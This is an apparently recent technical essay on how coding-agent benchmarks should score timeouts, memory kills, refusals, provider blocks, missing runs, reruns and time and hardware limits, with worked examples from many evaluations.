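| AGIBenchmark | Grade the work left | Rerun once |

The harness comparison by Dan and colleagues gave a second attempt to a run that hit the limit without passing, which favors slow systems.

### Work left at the deadline

More than half of the failed runs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 timed out. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code.

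A run that reaches its time limit may still have solved the task. An agent could fix a login bug in 30 minutes, then spend the next 20 testing the fix until time runs out. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 83% of Gemini's timed-out runs passed, compared with 11.8% of the graded timeouts in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Differences in the tasks and systems probably explain most of this gap. Gemini solved nearly all the Pro V2 tasks, while the Terminal-Bench figure includes some weak models. Many terminal tasks also end in a build or training run that is of little use half finished.

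Under the Artificial Analysis rule, those Gemini passes would score zero. These benchmarks otherwise grade the state an agent leaves behind, so grading that state at the deadline seems the better rule, as long as the evaluator also reports how many runs hit the limit. A zero is still defensible, since the agent had not declared the work finished and a user might not trust it.

The grader must be able to read the work. Stopping an agent in the middle of a Git command can leave lock files that could block the grader's own Git commands, so the Pro V2 grader deletes them. AGIBenchmark grades a run that reaches the time limit if it left gradable work, and otherwise reruns it.

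Treating a timeout as missing is harder to justify when the agent had its full budget. SkillsBench comes close to doing this, because it counts a timed-out run only when no finished run can replace it.

The exception is time lost because of the host machine. During one AGIBenchmark run, the laptop slept for about 40 minutes with its lid closed. The team kept the result because the run stayed within its limits and ended for a reason on the agent's side. Under the same rules, a pause long enough to use up the time limit would have counted against the model if the run had left work to grade. It would be better to subtract the pause or rerun the task.

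### Who caused the memory kill?

An operating system may kill a process that exceeds its memory limit. Liu and colleagues score a run that ends this way as the agent's failure. This is fair if the agent loaded a huge file that it could have read in pieces.

Sometimes a run goes wrong because of a flaw in the task. In Terminal-Bench 2.0's caffe-cifar-10 task, parallel builds ran out of memory until Z.ai reduced the number of processor cores visible to the container. Build tools often start one process per visible core, so an agent could ruin its run with an ordinary build command.

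The grader can also run out of memory. Some of the original SWE-Bench Pro graders did because they tested a whole repository, so Dan and colleagues narrowed the tests on 253 tasks. If the agent has already finished, the evaluator only needs to grade its patch again.

Platforms also enforce limits differently. AOS-Bench allowed 8 GiB of memory, but its containers did not stop agents from using more, so the team gave zero to any task completed after the first measurement above the limit. On the heavy workloads, 40% of Kimi K3's runs exceeded the limit and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A platform that enforced the limit might have ended the whole run, or killed only one process, which the agent could then restart.

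Memory records can often show whether the agent was responsible for an out-of-memory error. If the container exceeded its stated limit and the reference solution fits comfortably within that limit, the run counts as the agent's failure. If the host ran out of memory while the container was within its limit, the run should be repeated.

### Refusals, blocks and fallback models

Artificial Analysis scores a model's refusal as zero without a rerun, but if the provider blocks an attempt, it reruns the task up to ten times until an attempt completes. This removes almost all unpredictable blocks from the results. If a classifier had an independent 50% chance of blocking each attempt at a task, it would block the first attempt and all ten reruns only about 0.05% of the time (0.5¹¹). The published rate of blocked attempts excludes those that a rerun replaced, so it can greatly understate how often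 users would be blocked.

Accelerate Bench shows how much the treatment of a few blocks can matter. Anthropic's classifiers stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks because they flagged the sessions as cybersecurity or biology content. Liu and colleagues report three scores:

| Treatment of the three blocked runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 59.4% |
| Leave them out | 65.6% |
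| Use another model's results in their place | 65.2% |

When a request is flagged, Claude Code normally falls back to an older Claude model. The researchers' gateway sent every request to Opus 5.5, so the fallback could not work. The 59.4% is therefore a fair score for the setup they ran, but it understates what a user of the ordinary product would get. The 65.6% covers only 29 tasks, so it can only be compared with another system's score on the same 29. The 65.2% is a rough estimate of the ordinary product's score. It relies on results from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored higher than Opus 5.5 overall and is not one of the models Claude Code would have used.

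Evaluators disagree about how to score attempts that a fallback model completes. Artificial Analysis scores them like any other attempt. According to Liu and colleagues, the evaluation company Vals AI reports two Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for Claude Opus 5, one that includes the fallback's results and one that counts those tasks as failures. Liu and colleagues add that Davidovich and colleagues (2026) keep the fallback because an organization would deploy the product that way. This is reasonable if the score is for the product, but the score then describes a system of two models, and readers should know how many runs the fallback model finished.

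Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in two AOS-Bench reruns. The team left both unscored, along with 34 runs that the test setup had stopped. Artificial Analysis would have scored both refusals as zero.

### Crashes, broken graders and tasks nobody started

An agent crash normally counts as zero because a harness that crashes has failed its user, but the container may be the cause. Claude Code crashed on some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks because their containers lacked procps, a common package. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reported that fixing this and other environment problems raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A team whose own machines have the package would learn little from the lower score.

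A mismatch between a model and its server can look like a wrong answer. In AGIBenchmark, 64 runs of a small NVIDIA model ended because it replied with text instead of calling a tool. In 60 of them, the text was a tool call in a format the server software didn't recognize. The team kept the scores and also reported its main comparisons without this model. The low score is accurate for that model on that server, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on another server.

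Grader errors are the easiest to overlook because they can look like failures. In AOS-Bench, graders gave 153 runs a score of zero without running any tests, usually because the container lacked the test program pytest. The minimum check did not reveal this because some reference solutions install pytest themselves. Zhu and colleagues found these cases by searching for grader output that contained no test results.

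They removed all ten affected tasks for every system, along with an eleventh whose model judge had no working access key. Removing only the false zeros would have made the comparison depend on which systems' containers happened to have pytest. Removing the tasks moved Kimi K3 from second place to fourth in the heavy-workload ranking, which ordered systems by how much performance each lost when tasks overlapped.

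In other cases the agent or its harness breaks the grader. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 harness comparison, Pi and OpenCode gave agents a different version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its version of Node, and the grader then crashed. Dan and colleagues counted these runs as failures. That is defensible when comparing harnesses, but the agents' source code may have been correct, and grading the patches in a fresh container might have avoided the crashes.

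A task that never started can still be a failure. In AOS-Bench, the agent decides when to take on each task. On heavy workloads, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never took on 48% of the tasks it was offered, while Claude Opus 5 took on all of them. The tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro never took on should score zero because managing the work was part of the test. By contrast, three of GPT-5.6 Sol's 30 planned runs on medium workloads are missing because the container setup failed, which isn't evidence of how well the system performs.

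### Ability or reliability

Whether to count a run as a failure or as missing depends on what the score is for. Suppose a system has 100 planned runs. It solves the task in 70 and fails in 16. The provider blocks 4 runs, the provider's service fails during 6, and the evaluator loses the machine during the other 4.

Someone who wants to know what the model can do might leave out the last three groups and report 70 of 86, or 81%. This assumes that the omitted runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the others, which may be false. A company choosing a service should count the blocks and service failures as failed runs, because its own staff would meet them, but leave out the evaluator's lost machines. That gives 70 of 96, or 73%.

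Service failures still need care, because the evaluation's own load can cause them. SkillsBench executed up to 256 runs at once, which can trigger rate limits that an ordinary customer might never reach.

When an evaluation tests a retry policy, runs stopped by a service failure should count as failures for both the system with the policy and the system without it. If the evaluator reruns them all, the system without the policy gets the same help as the system with it, and the results no longer show the policy's main benefit.

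### A procedure to fix before the first run

Zhu and colleagues set a good example in AGIBenchmark. Their software gives each run exactly one reason for ending, and they decided on the list of reasons and how to respond to each before collecting results. The procedure below adapts their approach to coding benchmarks.

1. State whether the score should measure ability or a deployed service, and list every planned run.
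2. Check that each harness starts in each container, and that the grader still works after an agent has used the container.
3. Give each run one reason for ending, based on the logs and without looking at its grade.
4. If a fault outside the system stopped the run or kept it from starting, rerun it once with the same settings. Keep both records and use the second result, whatever it is. If the score is for a service, count the provider's own failures as zero instead.
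5. If the model refused or the provider blocked the run, score it zero and publish how often this happened. If the system includes a fallback model, grade the fallback's work. For an ability score, also report results on the tasks that no system refused and no provider blocked.
6. In all other cases, grade the work that remains, including after a timeout, a crash or a memory kill.
7. If the grader fails, regrade the saved work. If it can't judge the task reliably, drop the task for every system.
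8. If a run still has no grade, report the score twice, once with the run as a failure and once as a success. With 80 of 100 runs solved and four missing, the score lies between 80% and 84%.

A rerun should start from the beginning with the original budget. In the first version of Accelerate Bench, some replacement runs continued an interrupted session under a new eight-hour limit. An earlier set of results had 91 such continuations, ten of which used more than eight hours in total.

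Evaluators also need to decide in advance which copy counts if a run happens twice. In AGIBenchmark, 11 runs happened twice during a handover between rented machines, and the team chose which copies to keep using a table it had fixed beforehand. In eight of the pairs, the two copies had run with different graphics driver versions. In five of those eight, the copies also differed in their score or in whether the agent had received a planned correction to the task, so choosing between copies afterward could have changed the results.

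## How can missing and repeated runs change a comparison?

Missing runs distort results most when an evaluator compares two systems, because the systems rarely lose the same number of runs or lose them for the same reasons.

| System | Passed | Failed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| B | 56 | 32 | 12 |

A leads by 60% to 56% if the evaluator counts missing runs as failures. If they are left out, B leads with 56 passes in 88 runs (63.6%) to A's 60 in 98 (61.2%).

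Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the 14 missing runs. Counting them as failures assumes that none would have passed. Leaving them out assumes that each system would have passed its missing runs at the same rate as its completed ones, which is equivalent to adding between seven and eight passes for B and about one for A. As *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis* points out, any analysis of a study with missing data makes an assumption about those data.

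The evaluator can still work out how much the guess matters. In the best case for A, both of its missing runs would have passed and all of B's would have failed, so A wins by 62 to 56. In the worst case, A stays at 60 and B reaches 68. The true difference, A minus B, therefore lies between −8 and +6 points, and the order is not settled. If each system has n planned runs, a and b are their passes, and m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub> are their missing runs, then:

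(a − b − m<sub>B</sub>)/n ≤ A − B ≤ (a + m<sub>A</sub> − b)/n

These bounds cover only the missing runs. Even with none missing, a four-point gap on 100 tasks could easily be due to chance.

Evaluators can also calculate what pass rate among the missing runs would reverse the order. If that rate is the same for both systems, B overtakes A once it exceeds 40%. The comparison therefore depends on whether B's missing runs were on easy or hard tasks.

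### Missing at random or missing for a reason

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients drop out of trials. Chaplin and Dwan (2024), in *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, call data "missing at random" if their absence is unrelated to their true values, as it might be when a laboratory worker accidentally damages some blood samples. Data are "missing not at random" if, say, migraine patients skip their last appointment because they think the treatment isn't working. Analyzing only the remaining patients would then make the treatment look better than it is.

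A run in a coding benchmark can go missing because a cloud machine fails for reasons unrelated to the run. It can also go missing because the agent is struggling. For example, an agent that can't find the bug might start larger and larger test jobs until it crashes its container.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates missing answers and treats slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as purely random causes, on the grounds that they come from outside the model. This is doubtful for refusals, which depend on both the task and the model, and it can be wrong for failed requests too. In the first round of *MANGO Arena* (2026), where language models placed orders in a simulated supply chain, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests failed, along with eight from GPT-6 Luna. Luna had exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute, and its failures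 disappeared once the software kept to the limit. In the next round, seven of DeepSeek's requests still failed because the model used its entire output allowance on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. Both kinds of failure look like an empty reply, but only the rate-limit failures were unrelated to how the model works.

A fault that occurs at random moments is more likely to stop a longer run. Dan and colleagues found in their harness comparison that the median failed run used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median solved run by the same model and harness. Tokens are only a rough guide to time, but suppose that failing runs last twice as long as passing ones. If a fault stops 10% of the runs that would have passed, it will stop about 19% of those that would have failed (1 − 0.9²). For a system that truly passes 60 of 100 runs, dropping the stopped runs would leave about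 54 passes and 32 failures, which raises its score from 60% to 62.5%. A slower system would usually gain more.

Runs that reach a step limit can also be concentrated in a few systems. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran seven models three times each on 146 biology data problems, which they had to solve by writing code in at most 100 steps. All 119 runs that reached the limit came from the two Grok models. All of them failed, and the study rightly counted them as failures. Dropping them would have raised the two models' average score from about 24% to 27%, although neither had solved any more problems.

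*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, says that a few missing outcomes will not cause a problem, but that researchers should be concerned when the frequency or causes of dropout differ between groups. The example above raises this concern because one system is missing 12 runs and the other only two. If both systems had lost seven runs to the same power cut, the missing runs would be much less likely to bias the comparison.

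### Count every run where it was planned

Clinical researchers guard against some of these errors with intention-to-treat analysis. Chaplin and Dwan describe two principles behind it. Researchers analyze participants in the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they received, and measure the outcome for everyone. Some authors use the term for only one of these principles, so an evaluator who uses the term still has to say what happened to the missing runs.

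An experiment on SWE-bench Verified shows why the first principle matters for coding agents. *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested whether agents do better if they plan before editing code. It compared three workflows: editing without a separate planning step, planning without seeing the issue text, and planning with it. Each workflow was scheduled for 240 runs (40 tasks × two models × three repeats), for a total of 720. Planning and editing shared a budget of 12,000 tokens.

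When agents planned with the issue text, 109 of 240 runs passed (45.4%), compared with 55.4% for direct work. Of the runs that didn't pass, 67 never reached the editing stage, in 66 cases because planning had used up the budget. Excluding those 67 runs would raise the pass rate to 63.0% and make planning look almost eight points better than direct work instead of ten points worse. They belong in the score because the planning stage stopped them.

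One of the 720 runs has no grade. During planning, the agent requested the search tool grep, which the rules did not allow at that stage, and retries did not fix the error. After the runs ended, but before looking at each workflow's results, the researchers decided to analyze the data twice, counting the missing run once as a failure and once as a pass.

| Difference in success rate | Missing run fails | Missing run passes |
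|---|---|---|
| Planning with the issue text minus planning without it | +16.25 points | +16.67 points |
| Planning with the issue text minus direct work | −10.00 points | −9.58 points |

The two versions differ by 1/240, or 0.42 percentage points, so the missing run barely affects either estimate. The run could arguably count as a failure instead of as missing, because the agent's own request stopped it. Reporting both values removes the need to decide.

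Zhang and colleagues still downgraded the results from confirmatory to supporting evidence, because their plan had required a valid grade for all 1,200 runs in this part of the study, including 480 with a larger budget. That seems harsh, since the one run without a valid grade could not have changed the conclusion. A better rule would set a maximum width for the bounds in advance.

### Rerunning only the failures

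If an evaluator reruns missing runs, there may be nothing left to guess. But the choice of which runs to repeat can introduce a new bias. Suppose two systems each pass 60% of their runs. The evaluator finds something suspicious in half of the first system's failures and reruns them once, but reruns only 10% of the second system's failures. If p is the pass rate, s is the share of failures rerun, and reruns pass as often as first attempts, the new score is:

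p + (1 − p) × s × p

This gives 72% for one system and 62.4% for the other. The systems are equally good, and the 9.6-point gap comes entirely from the reruns.

The formula overstates the effect in practice, because failed runs are mostly on hard tasks. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) illustrates this with a system that solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its first attempts solve 50% overall, but nine in ten of the failures are on the hard half, so retrying each failure once raises the total only to 59%. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the total would reach 75%.

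Huang then estimated the effect from repeated runs of one OpenHands system on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Rerunning every failure once raised the share of tasks solved from 59.7% to 66.1%, so only about 16% of the reruns passed. A third attempt brought the total to 68.5% and a fourth to 70.0%.

With reruns that pass 16% of the time, the two equal systems would score 63.2% and 60.6%. That 2.6-point gap is much smaller than 9.6 points, but it's enough to change the order of many neighboring systems on a leaderboard. The estimate assumes that the evaluator picks failures to rerun at random. Picking the ones that came closest to passing would produce a larger gap.

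The second attempts in Dan and colleagues' harness comparison cause a mild form of this bias, because only stopped runs without a passing grade were rerun. Suppose 20 runs hit the limit and each has a 50% chance of passing, both at the deadline and in a rerun. On average, ten pass at the deadline and keep their grade. The other ten are rerun and five pass, for a total of 15. The average would have been ten if the evaluator had graded all 20 at the deadline, or rerun all 20 and counted only the new results. On 642 tasks, the extra five passes raise the score by 0.8 percentage points.

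Dan and colleagues did the reruns with fewer runs at once, presumably because a heavy load might have slowed the originals. They applied the same rule to all nine combinations of model and harness, which prevents deliberate favoritism. But the rule still favors slow combinations, because they hit the limit more often.

Uneven reruns matter more when the gap between harnesses is small. Kimi K3 solved 11 more tasks under OpenCode than under Pi, and a modest imbalance in successful reruns could explain much of that difference. Inkling's gap between the same two harnesses was 48 tasks, which reruns are unlikely to explain. To judge the smaller gap, a reader would need to know how many reruns each harness received and how many passed.

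### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Rerun every run that an outside fault stopped, whatever its grade | More computing, and some passes may turn into failures |
| Report the lowest and highest possible difference | The range may be too wide to rank the systems |
| Leave out a task for both systems if either has no grade | Fewer tasks, and often an easier set |
| Repeat the analysis under several assumptions | Several answers, and a temptation to pick one |
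| Keep a ledger of all planned runs | Extra record-keeping |

When a run is missing for a reason clearly outside the system, a rerun is the best remedy because it produces a real result. *ThunderSync* (2026), which tests models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 4.0, allows reruns only in this case and requires the same random seed. If a task remains unavailable, the evaluation counts as incomplete, and the team may not drop the task to improve the score. For Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues decide in advance which run will be the replacement, so nobody can choose the best of several.

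Bounds require no new runs and no assumption about why runs are missing, but they widen quickly as more runs go missing. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), which looks for human-like biases in AI models, only Anthropic's Fable model returned empty replies, in 2.2% of runs in one experiment and 19.6% in another. In the second experiment, the remaining runs showed a bias of +9.6 points, but the worst case was −8.5, so the direction of the bias was uncertain. The extreme cases are unlikely, since all of one system's missing runs would have to pass and all of the other's fail. But if a system still leads in its worst case, the missing runs can't change which system is ahead.

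Leaving out whole pairs helps when some tasks cause more crashes than others. Suppose that in the opening example A solved only two of the 12 tasks where B has no grade, and B failed both of the tasks where A has none. On the remaining 86 tasks, A has 58 passes (67.4%) and B has 56 (65.1%). A is ahead again because B no longer benefits from skipping hard tasks that A had to attempt. But both scores are higher than before and reflect little of how the agents perform on hard tasks. The method also fails if B tends to crash on runs it would have failed, since leaving out those pairs removes B's likely failures and any passes A has on the same tasks.

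An evaluator who isn't sure why runs are missing can try several methods of handling them and see whether the conclusion holds, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, used it in a study where models built a harness for playing puzzle games and then revised it twice. Across 27 such projects, the revisions raised the average score on unseen games by 2.80 points out of 100. However, some games involved fresh restarts or interrupted attempts with no recorded cause. This affected ten results on unseen games for the original harnesses and 26 for the final ones.

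| Treatment of the affected games | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded scores | 2.80 |
| Leave out each affected game for both versions | 2.56 |
| Leave out all seven projects with an affected game in either version | 1.02 |
| Allow any score from 0 to 100 | −0.21 to 6.46 |

Leaving out entire projects had the largest effect because all seven had improved, so the method removed only gains. Lehmann and Vahdati conclude that results excluded this way are not missing at random. The last row shows that a small gain can be sensitive to even a few affected results. Only 36 of 1,080 results (about 3%) were affected, yet the bounds are nearly seven points wide and include zero. The evaluator should name the main method before seeing the scores, to avoid choosing 2.80 or 1.02 to suit an argument.

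All of these methods require the evaluator to know which runs were planned. Medical trials track participants with a flow diagram that counts the people assigned to each group, those who received the treatment, those who completed the follow-up, and those in the analysis, with reasons for each loss. A coding benchmark can keep a similar record, with one row for each planned run that lists every attempt, why it ended and which grade counts. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) summarizes such records with coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In its additional experiments, coverage was 99.5% (2,062 of 2,073 runs).

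Evaluators should report coverage for each system separately, because an average can hide a difference between them. In the opening example, overall coverage is 93%, but it is 98% for A and 88% for B. The ledger might show that nine of B's 12 missing runs came from the same two repositories, both with unusually large test suites. The evaluator could then rerun those tasks for both systems on machines with more memory. The new results would do more to establish which system ranks higher than any assumption about how the missing runs would have ended.

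## How do time and hardware limits affect scores?

Extra memory can prevent crashes, but extra memory or time can also let an agent solve tasks it would otherwise fail. Two systems' scores on the same tasks are therefore not directly comparable if the systems ran under different limits.

### Why brief memory spikes stop runs

The software that runs containers has two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the memory that the machine reserves for a container in advance, and the hard limit is the most the container can use before the machine kills it. If a task's specification says 4 GB and the evaluator uses that figure for both settings, the machine will kill a container that normally needs 3 GB if it needs 4.1 GB for one second, even when plenty of memory is free.

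Coding agents often cause such spikes. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that the agent software itself used a steady 185 MB or so. When the agent ran tests or installed packages, memory use jumped to between 500 MB and 2 GB for one or two seconds, then fell back. The highest peak was 15.4 times the average, so average use is a poor guide for setting the hard limit.

Linux also offers a softer memory limit that slows a process down instead of killing it, so a run that avoids a crash can still run out of time. In tests reported in *TenonAgent* (2026), a control system based on soft limits prevented crashes but took almost five hours to finish a batch of scientific coding tasks. Many of those runs might have timed out under a benchmark's time limit.

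Evaluators don't always choose between these settings deliberately. According to Harbor's *Managing Resources*, they can use a task's memory figure as a guaranteed allocation, a hard limit, or both, or they can ignore it. They can also leave the choice to the container provider, so the same task can have different limits on two platforms. Because each task has only one memory figure, choosing "both" makes the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit equal.

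### Six resource settings, one model

Anthropic ran into this problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's machines killed any container that exceeded its specified resources, whereas the leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed their limits.

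Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's specification to no limit. The Claude model, harness and tasks stayed the same.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
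| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect. Raising resources to as much as three times the specification prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

Going from that point to no limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if every prevented error had become a pass, that would explain less than half of the gain, so the rest must come from runs that had previously failed without an infrastructure error. With more resources, agents could install large packages and run test suites that need a lot of memory.

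The figures also imply that scores rose by about two points between strict enforcement and three times the specification. A rise that small could be due to chance, but this does not show that the extra resources had no effect.

A memory limit can favor one model over another. In a task called bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing several large data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which works whether the limit is tight or loose.

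Anthropic saw the same trend in several Claude models, though its size varied. It has not rigorously tested other companies' models. On SWE-bench, it ran 227 tasks ten times each, with up to five times the baseline memory. The score with the most memory was only 1.54 points higher than at the baseline, probably because fixing a bug in a Python project rarely takes much memory.

Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. A three-point threshold is too low if one evaluator enforced strict limits and another had none, since that difference alone changed scores by six points.

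### What 32 times as much time changes

Buchanan and colleagues did a similar experiment with time. They gave some systems up to 32 times the normal limit on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which would turn a 15-minute limit into eight hours. Agents could stop as soon as they finished.

Under the normal limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own baseline harness. The longer limits removed most of this gap, although according to the paper's abstract they closed it. For GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

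So the model could solve most of the disputed tasks in either harness, but it took longer in Terminus-2. Suppose a task has a 15-minute limit, and a model needs 12 minutes in one harness and 20 in the other. It passes only in the first, and the score doesn't show that it would have passed in both with five more minutes. The gap under the normal limit still matters to a user who is waiting for the result, but it is a difference in speed. A reader who mistakes it for a difference in ability will expect the slower system to fail on work that it could finish with more time.

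Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, solved more tasks as the time limit grew, but leveled off below GPT 5.4 and GLM 5.1. Few of its runs still timed out at the longest limit, so lack of time cannot explain most of its remaining failures.

Extra time can also help an agent finish without making its work better. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks, such as finding and running a published model that estimates the redshift of galaxies. With the largest of three Qwen models, longer limits raised both the share of runs that finished and the quality of the finished work. With the two smaller models, more runs finished, but the average quality of the finished work fell. This pattern largely held among configurations that finished under every limit, which suggests that the drop in quality was not only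 due to weak runs that needed the extra time to finish.

In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), agents wrote test code that replaces parts of a program with stand-ins. Raising the time limit from 300 to 600 seconds greatly increased the share of this code that ran, to more than 91%, but did not make the stand-ins more faithful. On some measures, the stand-ins became less faithful. A grader that checked only whether the code ran would have recorded a large improvement.

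### A leaderboard entry with its own time limits

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results that seemed to put its agent, OB-1, at the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The maintainers then noticed that OpenBlock had set a 30-minute limit for every task, when the limit for most tasks was five minutes. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the change gave the agent more time on 75 tasks and less on three, and left two unchanged.

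The maintainers replaced the score with a footnote and asked for a new submission. They believed that OpenBlock had acted in good faith and had not realized that the change meant its results could not be compared with the others. OpenBlock reran the agent with the correct limits, and by the next day OB-1 was back in first place. OpenBlock (2025) announced a single score, 59.0%, without mentioning time limits, so readers cannot tell from the announcement how many points the extra time had added.

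An evaluator can easily make this mistake, because a single setting in Harbor, normally 1, multiplies the time limits of all tasks. After the incident, the maintainers clarified their documentation and added a checklist for approving submissions. In a later *leaderboard integrity update*, they listed OB-1's altered limits as a case of cheating. They now run automatic checks for wrong settings. Whether the change was deliberate matters for how to treat the submitter, but the score is unusable either way.

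### Three ways to set a limit

Giving every agent the same time and hardware limits makes a comparison fair only in that respect, and someone still has to decide what the limits should be.

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Measure what the reference solution needs and add a margin | An agent has to look for a solution first |
| Run agents with ample resources and choose a limit that rarely matters | Future agents may need more |
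| Report scores at many budgets | High cost, and no single number for a ranking |

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, contributors based each task's limits on their own use, which left some too tight. For version 2.1, if a limit was the problem, Buchanan and colleagues raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader had used, so 4 GB of memory use would mean a limit of at least 6 GB. They otherwise stayed close to the original limits, because these are part of a task's difficulty. They didn't tune each limit to the agents' results because that would have required many more runs and another subjective choice.

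Nine tasks had their time, memory or processor limits changed. In three of them, nothing else changed, and their average pass rates rose from 75.0% to 86.7%, from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%. The new limits seem to have removed an unfair obstacle without making hard tasks easy.

This method works better for memory than for time. A reference solution contains the finished answer, whereas an agent has to read files, try ideas and undo mistakes. If the reference runs in two minutes, the rule requires a limit of only three minutes, which might be too short for any agent. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 release announcement describes a broader test, which also counted a limit as too small if a frontier model's valid solution could not finish consistently.

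After finding that some Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks had budgets too small for the work, the maintainers chose the second method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processor power, then looked for settings that would not affect scores. They set a time limit of eight hours for every task. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or responses that exceed the model's maximum length.

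Anthropic recommends publishing both a guaranteed memory allocation and a higher hard limit, close enough together that an agent scores about the same at either one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the specification met this criterion. But the criterion only requires that the scores differ by no more than noise, and with few enough runs, even a five-point difference would qualify. It would be safer to set the largest acceptable difference in advance, such as one point, and collect enough runs to detect it.

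A time limit that is long enough for one model can be too short for another. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time even with eight hours per task. Terminal-Bench reports that Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard evaluation, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

The third method is to treat the score as a curve. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), allowing up to 10 million tokens per run on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. To compare these budgets with the usual ones, they converted other evaluators' time and turn limits into tokens, based on how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached those limits.

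| Benchmark | Usual budget per run | Budget tested | Gain beyond the top of the usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 points |

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. This is consistent with the small gains above, because 1 million is near the bottom of the usual range for Terminal-Bench and most of the gain comes before the top. An evaluator at the low end can therefore get a much lower score for the same model than one at the high end, although both budgets are common.

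The curves overstate what users would get from a single attempt, because agents could submit repeatedly and a task counted as solved if any submission was correct. In half of the runs, the agent also learned whether each submission was correct.

AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a fixed budget can hide part of the progress between generations. AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

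Evaluators can save money by estimating scores at several time limits from one set of long runs. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write tools for finding bugs, counted how many existing runs would have finished within 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 minutes. This method assumes that agents would have worked the same way under a shorter limit, which is doubtful if they know the limit. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has told agents how long they have, and AOS-Bench tells them how much memory and how many processor cores they have. An agent that knows it has only ten minutes might skip some checks and submit earlier, so estimates from long runs can understate its score.

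For a leaderboard that needs one number, the second method seems best, using the reference solution to check that every limit can be met. Evaluators need a curve to claim that a model can't do something, because the model may just have run out of budget.

### When a tight limit belongs in the test

A time or hardware limit is part of the task when it reflects a real need, such as software that has to run on small machines or users who need an answer within minutes. If the instruction for bn-fit-modify said that the solution must run in very little memory, it would be fair to fail models that install large packages. Failing them is much less fair when the limit is only a contributor's guess.

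*TML-Bench* (2026), a set of data science competitions, gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds because producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step are different skills. *cua-speedrun* (2026) makes speed the main result for agents that operate a desktop computer. It times only the task, not setup or grading.

Some deadlines come from the environment, such as a startup menu that disappears after a few seconds or a link that expires. For these cases, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes counting how many chances to act the agent had before it took the right action. Unlike a measurement in seconds, this count does not depend on hardware speed.

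A tight limit can also keep a benchmark useful after models have become too good for it. AISI capped its cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million tokens, although it knew models could do more with a higher limit. Without the cap, they succeeded so often that AISI could no longer estimate how long a task they could handle. The capped results are useful for comparing models, but they understate what an attacker with more money could achieve.

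Removing all limits also has a drawback, because agents are then not penalized for wasting time. Terminal-Bench (2026) sets no time or hardware limits for its Challenges, a separate set of large projects. Agents there often start a full test suite that takes more than 20 minutes when a few targeted tests would be enough.

### Minutes, tokens and dollars

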